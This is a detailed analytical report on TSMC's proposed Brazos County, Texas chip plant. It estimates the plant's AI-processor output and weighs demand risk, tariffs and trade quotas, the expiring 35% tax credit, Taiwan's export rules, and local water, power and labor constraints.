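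TSMC would be buying most of the plant's equipment just as this change began. A14, A13 and A12 all enter production before 2030, so the plant could open without High-NA scanners. Construction would start in 2027, and the designers would still have to decide whether to leave room in the building for those scanners and for a second kind of mask-making equipment.

### How many AI processors could one fab make?

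Public accounts of the application give no wafer capacity, so any estimate has to assume one. TSMC originally planned 20,000 wafers a month for its first Phoenix fab, and earlier Arizona costs suggest that $22.6 billion would pay for about that much capacity. A larger plant seems unlikely at this price, since TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of a leading-edge 2-nanometer fab at $25 billion to $35 billion, more than the Texas budget.

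The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The fab runs at 20,000 wafers a month all year, and every wafer carries AI chips.
- Each chip measures 25 by 32 millimeters, or 800 square millimeters, close to the largest a scanner can print in one exposure.
- 60% of the chips on a wafer are good enough to sell.
- Each processor contains two of these chips, as Nvidia's Blackwell does.
- 5% of the assembled processors fail in packaging, and there is enough memory for the rest.

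A common formula for the number of whole chips on a wafer is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts chips that would hang over the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and an 800-square-millimeter chip, the result is about 64.

The 60% yield is an informed guess. With one defect per ten square centimeters, about 45% of chips this large would have no defects. Designers also include spare circuits, so a company can switch off a faulty section and still sell the chip.

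If 60% of the chips on each wafer work, a wafer gives about 38 usable chips. The fab would process 240,000 wafers a year, enough for 9.2 million chips, or 4.6 million processors at two chips each. About 4.4 million processors would remain after packaging losses.

| Change to the assumptions | AI processors a year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 million |
| First year of production, at a quarter of full output | 1.1 million |
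| 40% yield | 2.9 million |
| Half the wafers go to phone or server chips | 2.2 million |
| Four large chips in each processor | 2.2 million |
| 23,000 wafers a month and 75% yield | 6.3 million |

Two of the lower estimates are quite realistic, because TSMC says the plant would also serve mobile devices and other kinds of computing, and AI processors are likely to contain more silicon by 2031. Each processor with more silicon would do more work, so the fall from 4.4 million to 2.2 million processors would not halve the computing power the plant supplied.

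An output of 4.4 million accelerators would equal 17% of the 26 million that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027. That figure overstates the plant's likely share, because the market will probably be much larger by the time it opens. If shipments grew by 25% a year after 2027, they would reach about 63 million in 2031. The plant could supply 7% of them at full output, but would supply less than 2% in its first year.

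TSMC has published no figure for its total advanced capacity in 2031. Press estimates from 2025 put N2 alone at around 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and a Texas fab's capacity would equal a fifth of that. Its share will be much smaller by 2031, after N2 output has more than doubled and A14 production has started. The plant's average yearly cost is about a tenth of what TSMC is spending on advanced processes this year, which is roughly $46 billion, or 70 to 80% of its budget.

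At 12 packages per wafer, 4.6 million processors a year would need about 32,000 packaging wafers a month. That is 60% more than the number of logic wafers the fab would produce, and about a sixth of the CoWoS output that TSMC may reach in 2027. Without new packaging capacity somewhere, most of the Texas plant's chips would have to wait to be packaged.

### The bet on demand in 2031

TSMC has better information about future demand than almost anyone else. Customers share their product plans early because TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the capacity and bring it to high output. TSMC also talks to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips. It has sent teams to check construction and power supply at American data centers, and Wei said in October that their reports were good.

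In July he acknowledged that adding up every customer's forecast would overstate real demand, TechSpot reports. For example, two chip designers may both expect to win the same cloud company's order, and each will ask TSMC for enough wafers to fill it. TSMC says it checks these requests against its own estimate of the whole market before it builds.

More customers are taking part in A14 development than did for N2 at the same stage. This is encouraging because customers can't easily move a finished design to Samsung or Intel. But a design commits them to a process, not to buying a set number of wafers in 2031, and TSMC has not announced an order that would fill a Texas fab. TSMC therefore has strong information about demand in 2028, when A14 starts, but much weaker information about the years when the Texas plant would need to earn back its cost.

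The main reason for doubt is how customers are paying. In November, Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip designer invests in a cloud company that spends the money on the designer's chips. The resulting orders are real but depend partly on the seller's money.

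Signs of strain appeared before the bank's warning. Shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys large numbers of Nvidia processors, dropped sharply the day before TSMC's October results. The chief executives of Intel and Broadcom have also said that funding for AI may run short, BusinessNext reports. Broadcom's doubts are harder to discount than those of Intel, which competes with TSMC. Broadcom designs AI chips and has TSMC make them, so its chief executive has little to gain from playing down demand.

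The Bank of England warned that trouble in one place could spread through the financial system, but it did not forecast a fall in AI spending. The danger for TSMC is that a fab takes years to build, while a cloud company can cut its orders within months if lenders refuse to refinance it. North American customers account for 79% of TSMC's revenue, so a credit squeeze in the United States would affect it quickly.

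A slump in AI spending in 2027 or 2028 could harm the Texas plant less than one in 2031, when TSMC would already have paid for the machines. After an earlier slump, TSMC could postpone the plant and still have customers by the time it opened. When the dot-com boom ended, TSMC's revenue fell by about 24% in 2001 and then recovered almost completely in 2002.

The case for the Texas plant also depends on demand continuing to grow after TSMC's other new factories open. TSMC is already building nearly 20 factories to close the present supply gap and plans several more in Arizona. If those can meet demand in 2031, a Texas fab would have little to do even without a slump. The growth forecast to 2029 supports the case for building, but does not show that demand will keep growing that long.

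### What TSMC could delay or cancel

Before construction begins, TSMC could drop the Texas proposal and lose only what it had spent on land and site studies, which is little compared with the plant's proposed cost of $22.6 billion. The company has given no firm schedule even for the newest part of its Arizona investment, and it has promised much less about Texas.

TSMC has cut spending quickly before. In January 2022 it planned to invest $40 billion to $44 billion that year, but by October it had lowered the figure to about $36 billion as demand for phones and computers weakened and some machines arrived late. It spent about $30 billion in 2023. That experience suggests that in a slump TSMC would delay equipment first, while keeping research and the most important new fabs on schedule.

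The same approach would work in Texas until about 2030, when most of the equipment is due. TSMC could fill only half the cleanroom or temporarily leave the whole building empty, as it did with its second Arizona fab. Leaving the building empty would save most of the money but still tie up several billion dollars and bring in no revenue.

TSMC would have fewer choices once production began. At $30,000 a wafer, full output would bring in about $7.2 billion a year. Running at half output would halve that revenue, while the cost of the machines and much of the payroll would stay the same. The company could switch the plant to another process, as it is now doing in Taiwan by converting 5-nanometer machines for 3-nanometer work. Switching takes time and helps only if demand has moved between processes, since a general slump would leave every line underused.

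TSMC could also meet part of a future shortage without the Brazos County plant, perhaps by using capacity at Terafab in the next county. But Musk has rejected Wei's condition that TSMC run any plant there. According to ABC News, Musk said, "We will build and run the fab," and that TSMC would at most sublease part of it. Unless Musk or Wei changes position, Terafab is more likely to compete with a TSMC plant for workers and machines than to replace it.

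## Government policy: tariffs, tax credits and Taiwan's export rules

TSMC could serve most of its American customers from Taiwan, where it builds faster and more cheaply. US policy encourages it to build in the United States instead, through a tariff on some imported chips, promised duty-free quotas for companies that build in the country, and a tax credit worth 35% of a factory's cost. Most of these incentives would be worth as much for a new fab in Arizona as for one in Texas. The tax credit is worth by far the most, but it covers only construction that begins by December 31, 2026, and TSMC plans to start in Brazos County in 2027.

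### How much more American chips cost

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States rather than Taiwan range from under 10% to 50%, partly because they measure different things. The lowest is from Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, which takes chips apart and models their manufacturing costs. He calculated in 2025 that TSMC spends less than 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan. In his model, equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, accounts for more than two-thirds of the cost, and wages account for less than 2%.

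Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost AMD between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. That price is negotiated, so it depends on how much of the extra production cost TSMC chooses to absorb.

The highest estimate comes from Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, who said in 2022 that production cost 50% more in America than in Taiwan, based on the company's fab in Washington state. But that fab makes old kinds of chips on cheap machines, so wages are a much larger share of its costs than they would be in a 2-nanometer plant. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for subsidies, modeled the cost of building a fab and running it for ten years. They estimated that this would cost about 30% more in America than in Taiwan, and attributed 40% to 70% of the American disadvantage to other governments' incentives.

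| Estimate | Method | Extra cost in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights, 2025 | Model of the cost of one wafer | Under 10% |
| Lisa Su, 2025 | Price AMD pays | 5% to 20% |
| Boston Consulting Group, 2020 | Model of ten years' total cost | About 30% |
| Morris Chang, 2022 | Experience at an older fab | 50% |

The two estimates from 2025 are the better guide to Texas because they concern advanced chips from a working American fab. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors in 2023 that fab buildings cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. The estimates are compatible with his statement because buildings account for a small share of a wafer's cost. If the multiple is four, the $8.6 billion of buildings in the Texas budget would cost about $2.2 billion in Taiwan. The difference of roughly $6.4 billion, spread over 20 years and 240,000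 wafers a year, adds about $1,340 to each wafer. The $14 billion of equipment, written off over five years, comes to $11,700 a wafer in either country. Once materials, power and wages are included, the more expensive buildings raise the cost of a wafer by less than a tenth.

TSMC would still have to pay that $6.4 billion upfront, years before the plant sold any chips. The federal tax credit would more than cover that amount if the plant qualified.

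### The tariffs in force

Since January 2026, the United States has charged a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced imported logic chips. The duty has had little effect on AI so far because anything that goes into American data centers is exempt (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). Importers brought in $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of the year and paid almost no duty on them. The full 25% on all of them would have been nearly $36 billion.

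The duty rests on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The administration was due to finish a review that could end the data-center exemption by July 1, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had not published one by late August. Soon afterward, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted a broad tariff on chips, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. No broad tariff had become public by early December.

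Taiwanese goods in general also face a 10% tariff, which matters less here. An earlier "reciprocal" tariff lost its legal basis, and its temporary 10% replacement was set to expire on July 24, according to Shu's *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains* (2026). The current tariff replaced it that day under a law on unfair trade practices. Economists at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expected very little effect on advanced chips, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026).

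A smaller measure, a 15% tariff on polysilicon (the purified silicon used to make wafers and solar cells), was due to start on December 4. According to *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026), Taiwan's cabinet pointed out that chip-related firms with American investments could get exemptions. Lutnick's plan for chips also follows Washington's preferred approach of threatening a tariff that companies can avoid by building a factory in the United States.

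### A quota tied to American factories

The January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan follows that pattern and sets a formula for it. The offices that serve in place of embassies between the two governments signed a memorandum on January 15. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* describes a duty-free quota for Taiwanese companies building chip plants in the United States. During an approved construction period, each company can import up to 2.5 times the planned output of its new plant without paying any Section 232 duty. Companies pay a reduced rate on imports above the quota. After the plant is finished, the multiple falls to 1.5.

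Suppose TSMC builds a fab for 20,000 wafers a month, a plausible size for the Texas plant:

| | American output | Duty-free imports | Total free of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 0 | 50,000 wafers a month | 50,000 |
| After completion, at full output | 20,000 | 30,000 wafers a month | 50,000 |

The total stays the same because each wafer the new fab makes replaces one that TSMC used to import, so American customers would lose no supply when the plant opened and the quota shrank. The quota is largest before the fab produces anything, which gives a company a reason to start building soon but less reason to finish quickly. That is presumably why officials have to approve the construction period.

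At $30,000 a wafer, 50,000 wafers a month would be worth $18 billion a year, and a 25% duty on them would be $4.5 billion. Once the plant is complete, the quota would save up to $2.7 billion a year in duty. Even at the top of Su's range, an American wafer would cost a customer $6,000 more, which is less than the $7,500 duty on an imported one.

TSMC would probably gain much less than this from the Texas plant. The importer pays the duty, and that is often a customer or a server maker, though TSMC might have to absorb some of it by charging lower prices. TSMC may also already get most of the quota it needs from Arizona, where five fabs have not begun production. If they averaged 25,000 wafers a month, as planned for the first two, and all five counted at once, they would bring a quota of 312,500 wafers a month. That is about three times the press estimates of TSMC's entire N2 output at the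 end of 2026. A further 50,000 from Texas would help only if TSMC's taxable shipments to the United States exceeded the Arizona quota, and building the same fab in Phoenix would add just as much.

The basic terms are unsettled. The fact sheet gives no unit for capacity, which could be wafers, chips or dollars. The choice matters because a wafer of AI processors is worth many times a wafer of older chips. NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* reports that the two sides still had to negotiate each company's quota and the list of exemptions. Taiwan's negotiators want both settled before any broad chip tariff begins. Otherwise, TSMC's customers could pay the duty for months while officials worked out how much TSMC was allowed to ship.

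The Commerce fact sheet also says that Taiwanese companies "will make" at least $250 billion of new direct investments in the United States, and that Taiwan will guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit to help more companies follow. The *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from USTR, the office that negotiates American trade deals, says the memorandum "contemplates" that Taiwanese companies will invest more. USTR's wording is more cautious and more accurate, because a government can't promise what a private company will build. Neither summary commits TSMC to Brazos County.

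The credit guarantees could matter more to Texas than to Arizona. TSMC's suppliers of chemicals, gases and parts have had years to settle around Phoenix, but few have a reason yet to move to College Station. Many are small firms that would struggle to borrow for an American plant without a guarantee. The two governments also plan industrial parks for such companies, but the fact sheets don't list any sites.

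### The 35% tax credit

Congress created a 25% advanced manufacturing investment credit in the CHIPS Act of 2022 to lower the cost of building chip factories. Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that a 2025 law raised the credit to 35% for property that enters service after 2025, but did not change the deadline for starting construction.

The credit applies to a company's "qualified investment", which is the cost of eligible property that enters service in a given year. Eligible property is tangible, loses value over time and is integral to running the factory. This includes machines and the buildings that house them, but not offices or land, which doesn't wear out. Under Treasury Department (2024) regulations, chip manufacturing includes front-end work, packaging and the growing of raw silicon crystals. A company can choose to receive the credit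 as a payment, so it benefits even if it owes little tax.

TSMC could also lose the tax credit if it materially expands its fab in Nanjing, China. A company that materially expands chip capacity in a "country of concern" can't claim the credit that year and may have to repay earlier credits, according to *Semiconductor Industry Receives Long-Awaited Tax Credit Guidance From Treasury* (2024), a summary by the law firm McDermott.

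On the Texas budget the credit would dwarf the school tax saving:

| Case | Qualified investment | Credit at 35% | Multiple of the $354.1 million school tax saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buildings and equipment qualify | $22.6 billion | $7.9 billion | 22 |
| Only the equipment qualifies | $14 billion | $4.9 billion | 14 |
| Construction begins in 2027, under present law | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The figure for a qualifying plant would probably be nearer the top, since most of the real property is the fab itself. TSMC would also get the money sooner, because most of the credit would arrive around 2031, when the machines enter service, while the school tax saving is spread over 15 years. At a 10% discount rate, $7.9 billion in 2031 is worth about $5.4 billion in 2027, roughly 27 times the school tax saving discounted the same way. A company that claims the credit gives up some later tax deductions,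 which would reduce the advantage but still leave it very large.

### Would a plant begun in 2027 qualify?

A Texas plant begun in 2027 would not get the tax credit unless Congress changes the law or TSMC can show that construction legally began earlier. TSMC could show this through physical work of a significant nature, which McDermott notes can take place on or off the site, or by paying or incurring at least 5% of the project's cost, about $1.1 billion here. It must then build continuously or make continuous efforts, which it can show, for example, by spending 5% of the total cost every year after the first. TSMC's planned spending in Texas would easily meet that threshold.

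TSMC could in theory keep the credit with a large enough effort in December 2026, but it has announced no such step. The Texas tax agreement depends on a finding that TSMC would go elsewhere without it, which would be hard to argue if the company had already started building in Brazos County. Work finished before the agreement is signed might also lose the state discount.

TSMC may be able to claim the credit for Arizona fabs that it starts after the deadline. The Treasury treats several factories as a single project if one taxpayer owns them at some point during construction and they meet any two of seven further conditions, one of which is that they stand on contiguous land. If construction of any part began in time, the owner can more easily claim the credit for parts finished after 2026, according to McDermott. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, less than four weeks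 before the deadline. A fab started years later on adjoining land could qualify if it counted as part of the same project.

A plant in Brazos County would be much harder to count as part of a project in Phoenix. It would pass the ownership test, since TSMC Arizona Corporation is the applicant in Texas too. But the sites are about a thousand miles apart, and a separate campus would normally have its own permits and contractors. TSMC could not be sure that a new plant in Arizona would count either, because the Internal Revenue Service won't rule in advance on when construction began. Still, if the single-project rule covers a plant in Phoenix but not one in Texas, the federal credit gives Arizona an advantage of up to $7.9 billion on a plant with the same budget, far more than the school tax discount could offset.

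TSMC's managers surely know this, and they applied in Texas anyway. Perhaps they expect an extension, or doubt that the single-project rule covers the next Arizona fab. They may also think Phoenix will run short of workers or land, which would make a subsidy for building there worth less than it appears.

### The attempt to extend the credit

On November 19, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the credit for five years. The Korean journalist 박지은 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진*, reported on November 27 that the bill was with the Senate Finance Committee and that the deadline had not changed. The sponsors represent the two states that TSMC is comparing, and an extension would put those states back on equal terms. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Cornyn presents the bill as a way to outcompete China.

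The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat had already called for an extension in August, Leddy reports, and a separate House bill would extend the credit through 2031. That support is unusually broad, but Congress has very little time, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, must be reintroduced. A later law could restore the credit for plants begun in 2027, and TSMC might delay construction to see whether one passed.

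Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, wants the credit to run until 2032. He argues that because fabs take so long to plan, a lasting credit does more than a higher but short-lived one. He also thinks tariffs give companies a reason to build in America while the credit makes it affordable, so neither can replace the other. Michel (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls the credit a subsidy for data centers and the AI buildout and wants Congress to let it lapse.

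Gelsinger's point about timing applies to the Texas proposal, because a credit that ends in 2026 can't influence a plant that TSMC is still deciding whether to build. Michel's position also has some force here. TSMC has more cash than it needs for the plant, keeps about two-thirds of its revenue after production costs and can't meet demand, so it might well build in the United States without a 35% credit. The industry often cites the more than $825 billion of private investment announced in 30 states since the CHIPS Act, but that total doesn't settle the argument because it includes projects that companies would have built anyway.

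No CHIPS Act grant is known to cover the Texas plant. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, finalized in November 2024, is for its first three Phoenix fabs. The act set aside $39 billion for manufacturing grants, and the government had committed most of it by early 2025. TSMC would need a new award for Texas and has not announced a request for one.

### Washington's explanation and TSMC's

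The Department of Commerce and TSMC gave different reasons for the company's July pledge of another $100 billion for Arizona. The department announced it "as a result of the historic deal" with Taiwan. Wei told investors the money was for advanced processes and packaging "to support the strong multi-year demand from our leading US customers", Deng reported the same day.

The administration wants credit for the deal, while a chief executive would rather tell shareholders that customers need the factories than that a government demanded them. Government pressure and customer demand are compatible explanations. Strong demand explains why TSMC needs more fabs, but not why it would put them in a country where each one costs more. Some customers want chips from American plants, perhaps partly because they fear tariffs themselves.

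The order of events doesn't distinguish between TSMC's possible motives either. TSMC made its earlier $100 billion pledge in March 2025, ten months before the deal, but President Trump was already threatening tariffs on Taiwanese chips, so TSMC could have been responding to the threat.

Official texts are good evidence of what TSMC stands to gain, but not of whether it was following its customers or giving way to pressure. The tax deadline may offer a better test. If Congress lets the credit lapse and TSMC still breaks ground in Texas in 2027, the credit can't have been essential. If TSMC drops the plan, the cause would be less clear, since weaker demand could also explain it.

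### What Taiwan allows TSMC to build abroad

TSMC also needs permission from Taiwan's government. Under the Statute for Industrial Innovation, a company must get approval from the Ministry of Economic Affairs before making an overseas investment of more than NT$1.5 billion (about $50 million). The Texas plant would cost about NT$710 billion. A 2025 amendment strengthened the government's power to refuse an investment or attach conditions, for example if the investment would harm national security or Taiwan's economic development. TSMC has not decided to build the Texas plant and has not announced an approval for it.

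Taiwan also wants to keep its newest technology at home. Under the "N-1" rule, as officials described it in 2025, plants abroad must stay at least one generation behind the newest in production in Taiwan. Late that year, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council described a stricter version, N-2, which would keep plants abroad two generations behind.

The effect in 2031 depends on what counts as a generation. A16 is closely related to N2, as A13 and A12 are to A14, and the next full generation could reach volume production in Taiwan around 2031. If only full generations count, the newest process TSMC could use in Texas would be:

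| Newest generation in Taiwan when the plant opens | Under N-1 | Under N-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A14 family | N2 or A16 | N3 |
| The generation after A14 | A14 family | N2 or A16 |

Only the N3 case conflicts with the Texas application, in which TSMC promises 2-nanometer or more advanced chips. It is also the least likely case, because so strict a rule would already conflict with TSMC's plans in Arizona. The company intends to make N3 chips there in 2027, when N2 will be the newest full generation in Taiwan and N3 only one behind. So officials either count A16 as a generation of its own or apply the N-2 rule loosely. TSMC has also listed A14 for Phoenix, according to Deutscher, which suggests it expects to be allowed to use that process abroad eventually.

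Taiwan's rule is therefore unlikely to stop the plant, but it could determine how useful the plant is. If the next generation were delayed in Taiwan, Texas would be limited to an older process for longer. Delaying the Texas plant until 2032 would give it a better chance of opening with A14.

### American security and Taiwanese worries

One argument for bringing fabs to the United States is that it has so few now. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the American share of the world's wafer fabrication fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, and most chips now come from East Asia. Dependence on Taiwan is far greater for advanced chips. An earthquake, blockade or war there could cut Nvidia, Apple and AMD off from most of their supply, which no other company could replace for years.

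A Texas fab would only partly reduce that risk. At full output it might supply around 7% of the world's AI accelerators in 2031, and those would still need memory from companies that make most of it in Asia. American fabs also depend on process recipes and engineers from Taiwan, so a long war would hurt them even if their buildings were undamaged. They would still give American buyers some output during a crisis and a trained workforce to expand from. A fab in Arizona would do the same, though a second site in Texas would protect against a fire or power failure in Phoenix.

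TSMC's American factories have raised concerns in Taiwan. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips gives other countries a reason to protect the island from China, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Critics argue that the United States would have less reason to help if it could get its chips at home. Opposition politicians, including former president Ma Ying-jeou, attacked the government over TSMC's March 2025 pledge. Some also fear that engineers and suppliers will follow the fabs abroad, and Taiwan's own credit guarantees would help the suppliers leave.

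The two governments disagree about how much of Taiwan's chip industry should move to the United States. After the January deal, Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the country. Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's negotiators, replied that this was impossible. TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips, and it has since expanded its plans there.

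One fab in Brazos County would hardly change that balance, since TSMC plans 13 more plants in Taiwan over the next several years and keeps its main research there. No one can test whether the silicon shield works, because American policy toward Taiwan also depends on alliances, military strategy and who is president. But Taiwan's ministry has to review each large investment, and it would find the six-fab Texas hub that the Economic Daily News described in September much harder to approve than a single plant.

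## Local evidence: water, electricity, workers and residents

Brazos County could probably supply enough water for one TSMC fab, and Texas A&M University could help staff it. Construction workers would be harder to find, because Elon Musk's Terafab complex in neighboring Grimes County would need the same trades in the same years. Electricity is the biggest unknown, since no power agreement for the TSMC site has become public.

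### Water

A fab rinses its wafers repeatedly as it builds up the circuits. Tap water would leave minerals and particles that ruin chips, so the fab purifies it until almost nothing but water is left. More advanced chips go through more steps and need more of this ultrapure water, according to Area Development, a magazine about industrial sites. Fabs also use water in cooling towers, where much of it evaporates, and in scrubbers, which clean exhaust gases.

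TSMC's first Phoenix fab is the best guide to how much water the Texas plant would use. Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025) reports that, by the company's figures, the fab was using about 4.75 million gallons a day in August 2025, 65% of it recycled. The fab therefore needed about 1.7 million gallons of new water a day.

The numbers for the later fabs are projections. The first three Phoenix fabs together should use 16.4 million gallons of water a day, of which the city would provide only 4.2 million, or 1.4 million for each fab. TSMC is also building a plant there to clean industrial wastewater for reuse. It should open in 2028 with a recycling rate of 85%, and TSMC wants to raise that to at least 90% later.

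If the Texas fab used 5.5 million gallons a day, the average for the three Phoenix fabs, it would need about 1.9 million gallons of new water a day at a 65% recycling rate and 0.8 million at 85%. The lower figure is optimistic because it assumes that TSMC would build a similar reclamation plant in Texas, and because no such plant can recover water that evaporates from cooling towers. Keisuke Ikehata, a water engineer at Texas State University, gave The Texas Tribune (2026) a similar range of one to two million gallons a day for a typical North American chip plant.

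| | Million gallons a day | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| First Phoenix fab, all water | 4.75 | Reported use, 2025 |
| First Phoenix fab, new water | 1.7 | Calculated from reported use |
| Three Phoenix fabs, new water | 4.2 | Projection |
| One Texas fab, new water | 0.8 to 1.9 | Estimate from Phoenix |
| City of Bryan | About 30 | Calculated from a press comparison |
| Planned pipeline to Georgetown | Up to 89 | Permitted pumping |
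| All permits for the local aquifer layer | 291 | Permitted; only a fraction is pumped |

The last three figures come from The Texas Tribune (2025), which covered a fight over water from the Simsboro Formation, the part of the Carrizo-Wilcox Aquifer that Bryan, College Station and Texas A&M depend on. Upwell Water, a California company, plans to pump up to 89 million gallons a day from the same formation, about 30 miles north, and send it to the fast-growing city of Georgetown. One TSMC fab would need at most about 2% of that amount.

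Texas law gives landowners the right to pump the water under their land. The Brazos Valley Groundwater Conservation District issues the permits, but its manager, Alan Day, says he can't stop anyone who meets the requirements. The district requires every user to cut back once water levels in wells have dropped 262 feet from where they were in 2000.

By March 2025 the water levels had dropped a quarter of the way to the limit. At that pace they would reach it in another 75 years, but Day said computer models showed the district reaching it in six years if everyone suddenly pumped all they were allowed to. He doesn't expect that, because many farmers hold permits for far more water than they will use.

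The rules would therefore make it fairly easy for TSMC to get a permit, but they would not protect the plant from its neighbors' pumping. That risk matters less for opening the plant in 2031 than for the 40 years over which TSMC forecasts benefits. Texas A&M sued in 2024 to reopen the Upwell permits, and both cities joined the case. Even if they win, the exports would not end, since Georgetown has commissioned two other pipelines from the same aquifer.

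Samsung solved the problem in Taylor by piping in water from elsewhere. Bellon (2021) reported that a Canadian utility had agreed to build a 25-mile pipeline to the plant, and county official Bill Gravell promised that existing water sources would not suffer. That may be true of Taylor's own supply, but the Texas Tribune lists a pipeline to Taylor and the Samsung complex among the projects that draw on the Carrizo-Wilcox aquifer, so some of the burden falls on the aquifer's other users.

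The size of the campus is a better reason for concern about water than the first fab. Darko (2026), in *TSMC eyes Brazos Valley for new chip factory*, asked on local television what the project would mean for the region's groundwater. One fab would add demand equal to about 3 to 6% of Bryan's. Nearly twenty fabs could fit on the site at Phoenix's density, and together they would need about 28 million gallons a day, almost as much as all of Bryan uses. A county that agrees to supply the first fab should therefore ask how much water the company would want for any others.

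### Electricity

A fab runs day and night, and its pumps, chillers and air-handling machines use power even when few wafers are moving. A single extreme ultraviolet scanner draws more than a megawatt. TSMC has not published a power demand figure for the Brazos County plant. In plans for its first Phoenix fab, projected peak demand was about 200 megawatts, probably more than the average use. A Texas fab of similar capacity, with a newer process and more scanners, might need 200 to 300 megawatts.

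That is about 0.3% of the highest demand ever recorded on the state's main grid. The difficulty is that many other users also want to connect. By May 2026, large projects had asked the grid's operator, ERCOT, for 439 gigawatts, five times the record demand, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Data centers accounted for about 89% of that, but the remaining requests, about 48 gigawatts, still equal more than half of the record.

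Energy experts told the newspaper that developers are unlikely to build all of these projects. A developer can request power at several sites and build at only one, so the total is a poor guide to future demand. But requests for projects that may never be built still take up engineers' time, because the operator has to work out which lines and substations each project would need. TSMC's main risk is therefore a late connection. Most of its machines would arrive in 2030, and if the plant weren't connected until 2032, they couldn't run before then.

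Reliability matters as much as the date, since even a brief power cut can ruin wafers in the machines. Samsung's older fab in Austin lost power in the winter storm of February 2021 and took more than a month to recover. When Samsung was choosing a site for its next fab later that year, the chief executive of Oncor, a large Texas power-line company, met Samsung's president and, Bellon reports, assured him that industrial users on Oncor's network had no outages in the storm. Gravell also credited the governor's office with helping secure the supply.

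TSMC will probably want similar assurances. Texas could compete for the plant by offering them, at little cost to taxpayers. A firm date for a reliable connection might be worth more to TSMC than the school tax discount, which would not make up for a year's delay.

### Workers

The Bryan–College Station area has almost 300,000 people. If about half of them are in the labor force, TSMC's 2,099 permanent jobs would equal 1.4% of the labor force. An employer that pays an average of about $133,000 can fill that many jobs without great difficulty, but very few of the people it hires will have worked in a chip plant before.

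Texas A&M is the county's main advantage. It has more than 20,000 engineering students, many of whom now leave the area after graduating. The university system is also putting up a building in Bryan for its Semiconductor Institute. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists a cost of $144.9 million and a completion date of January 2028, in time for TSMC's main hiring years. Texas A&M University System's *Texas Semiconductor Summit highlights industry's future of expansion, innovation* mentions an agreement to exchange students and researchers with a group of Taiwanese universities.

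These programs will help more with engineers than with technicians, who keep the machines running and make up a large part of any fab's staff. Technicians usually train at two-year colleges or on the job. TSMC would have to set up much of that training with local colleges, as it has in Phoenix.

TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that it would also bring many people to Texas from elsewhere. The company sent hundreds of its first American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training. In 2023 it sought visas for about 500 Taiwanese specialists to help install equipment in Phoenix, and local construction unions objected that Americans could do the work. In August 2024 the New York Times reported that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan.

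If TSMC started in Texas with the same mix of workers, about 1,000 of the 2,099 jobs would go to people from Taiwan, at least at first. The share should be lower because the company now has thousands of employees in Phoenix, some with several years' experience of running an American fab. But TSMC will be opening more fabs in Phoenix at about the same time, so it would have to replace any engineers it moved to Texas.

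Construction is a much bigger strain. The peak of about 18,000 workers in 2029 would equal around 12% of the local labor force, so most of them would have to come from elsewhere. Houston has many pipefitters, welders and electricians who build refineries and chemical plants, but they would need to learn the cleaner methods that fabs require and find housing in a town where students already rent much of it.

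### Terafab, one county away

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a joint project of his companies SpaceX, Tesla and xAI. He wants to make AI chips there for self-driving vehicles, robots and data centers in space. The site is at Gibbons Creek Reservoir, near a closed coal power station and, according to ConstructConnect's *Texas Chip Project Terafab Could Cost Up to $119 Billion* (2026), 15 to 20 miles east of Texas A&M. ABC13's *Residents of quiet Grimes County community express concern* (2026) reports that Musk has shown a video of a factory with 100 million square feet of space, more than 15 times as much as the Pentagon.

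Musk's target for output is even harder to believe. CRE Daily's *SpaceX JV Targets Texas Chip Campus Near College Station* reports that Terafab aims to make enough chips each year for a terawatt of computing. At two kilowatts per processor, the 4.4 million AI processors that TSMC's Texas fab might make in a year would use about 9 gigawatts. Musk would need more than a hundred such fabs to reach a terawatt, and Terafab's full budget of $119 billion would pay for about five at $22.6 billion each.

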